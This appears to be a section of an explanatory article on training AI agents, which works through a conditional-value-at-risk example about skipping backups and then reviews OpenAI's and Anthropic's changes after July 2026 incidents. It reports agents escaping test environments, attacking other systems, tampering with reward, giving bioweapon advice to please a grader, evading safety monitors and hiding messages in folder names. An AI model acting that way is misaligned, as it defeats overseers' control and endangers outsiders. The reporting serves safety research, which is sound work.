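### Giving more weight to the worst attempts

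Ordinary training raises the average reward, so 999 successes can easily outweigh one disaster. A risk-sensitive objective gives bad results more weight. A common one is conditional value at risk, the average reward over the worst attempts, such as the worst 1 percent.

Suppose an agent skips the backup in 10,000 attempts. About 9,000 pass with a reward of 1, about 990 fail with a reward of 0, and ten end in a disaster, for which the grader gives −50. The worst 1 percent is 100 attempts, made up of the ten disasters and 90 ordinary failures. Disasters are a thousandth of all attempts but a tenth of this group, so

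conditional value at risk = (10 × −50 + 90 × 0) / 100 = −5

If the agent makes the backup every time, about 2,000 attempts fail, but none disastrously. Its worst 100 attempts all score 0, so its conditional value at risk is 0.

| | Average reward | Average of the worst 1% | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the backup | 0.85 | −5 | 0.25 |
| Makes the backup | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut scores 0.05 higher than the careful route on average reward but 5 lower on the worst 1 percent of attempts. On the worst 20 percent, the shortcut scores higher again, because its worst 20 percent include about 1,000 passes, which outweigh the disasters, while the careful route's are all failures. A developer therefore needs some idea of how rare the disaster is when choosing what share of attempts to measure.

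An agent trained only on its worst 1 percent would also have no reason to be useful, because failing every task harmlessly would score 0, the same as the careful agent. Developers can instead add the two measures together. With these numbers, a weight just over 0.01 on the worst 1 percent puts the careful route ahead, but a much larger weight risks producing an agent that avoids hard tasks.

The grader still has to detect a disaster and score it below an ordinary failure. If both get 0, the worst 1 percent of outcomes scores the same for either route. The disaster also has to happen during training, and a batch of 1,000 shortcut attempts has a 37 percent chance of containing none. The method would work best combined with rigged tasks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists an objective of this kind among its recent changes.

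### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July 2026

Both companies have moved toward judging how their models act. In its August plan, OpenAI says it is extending alignment reward models, which score how an agent behaves as well as whether it succeeds, across reinforcement learning for its most capable models. It is adding training against actions that could harm outsiders, and training models to be more honest about what they have done. It also plans to set severity thresholds for misbehavior during a run, which would determine whether staff contain the problem at once, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next one.

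OpenAI had developed many of these methods before the break-in at Hugging Face and is now applying them more widely. It has not published measurements of how they changed any model's behavior. The hundredfold drop it reported in attacks on infrastructure came from changes to software and instructions, not training.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect agents that probe their surroundings or try to escape. The version used in tests blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, Anthropic modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but doesn't explain how. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed. Some high-risk environments still needed manual review, and others needed an updated classifier.

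Anthropic has not published before-and-after rates for these changes either. The closest it has to a measured effect comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model, without the usual protections, on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

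Comparison with the earlier version of the model shows that the extra training made the difference. It is weaker evidence that repairing environments works. To test that, Anthropic would need to train another copy on repaired versions of the same 80 environments, and it doesn't describe doing so. A concentrated set of flawed tasks may also have a much larger effect than a few scattered among thousands of sound ones. Anthropic reports separately that training environments designed to teach good conduct can substantially reduce cheating, and it believes its work in the spring is a major reason its public models did better. It also suspects that the flaws it missed contributed to the July incidents.

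Repairing an environment doesn't undo what a model has learned in it. After OpenAI rebuilt its compromised package server in July, agents began leaving each other messages again, this time hidden in folder names. Their model had trained during the weeks when the first message board was available, and OpenAI found that this training had reinforced the use of improvised channels.

For such cases, the US agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which National Law Review describes as recovering from an incident without reinforcing the behavior that caused it or making later misbehavior harder to detect. Anthropic's February decision to discard three days of training meets the first condition, because it restored a version of the model from before the habit appeared. Discarding three days of training is also easier than discarding two months, because the developer loses far less work.
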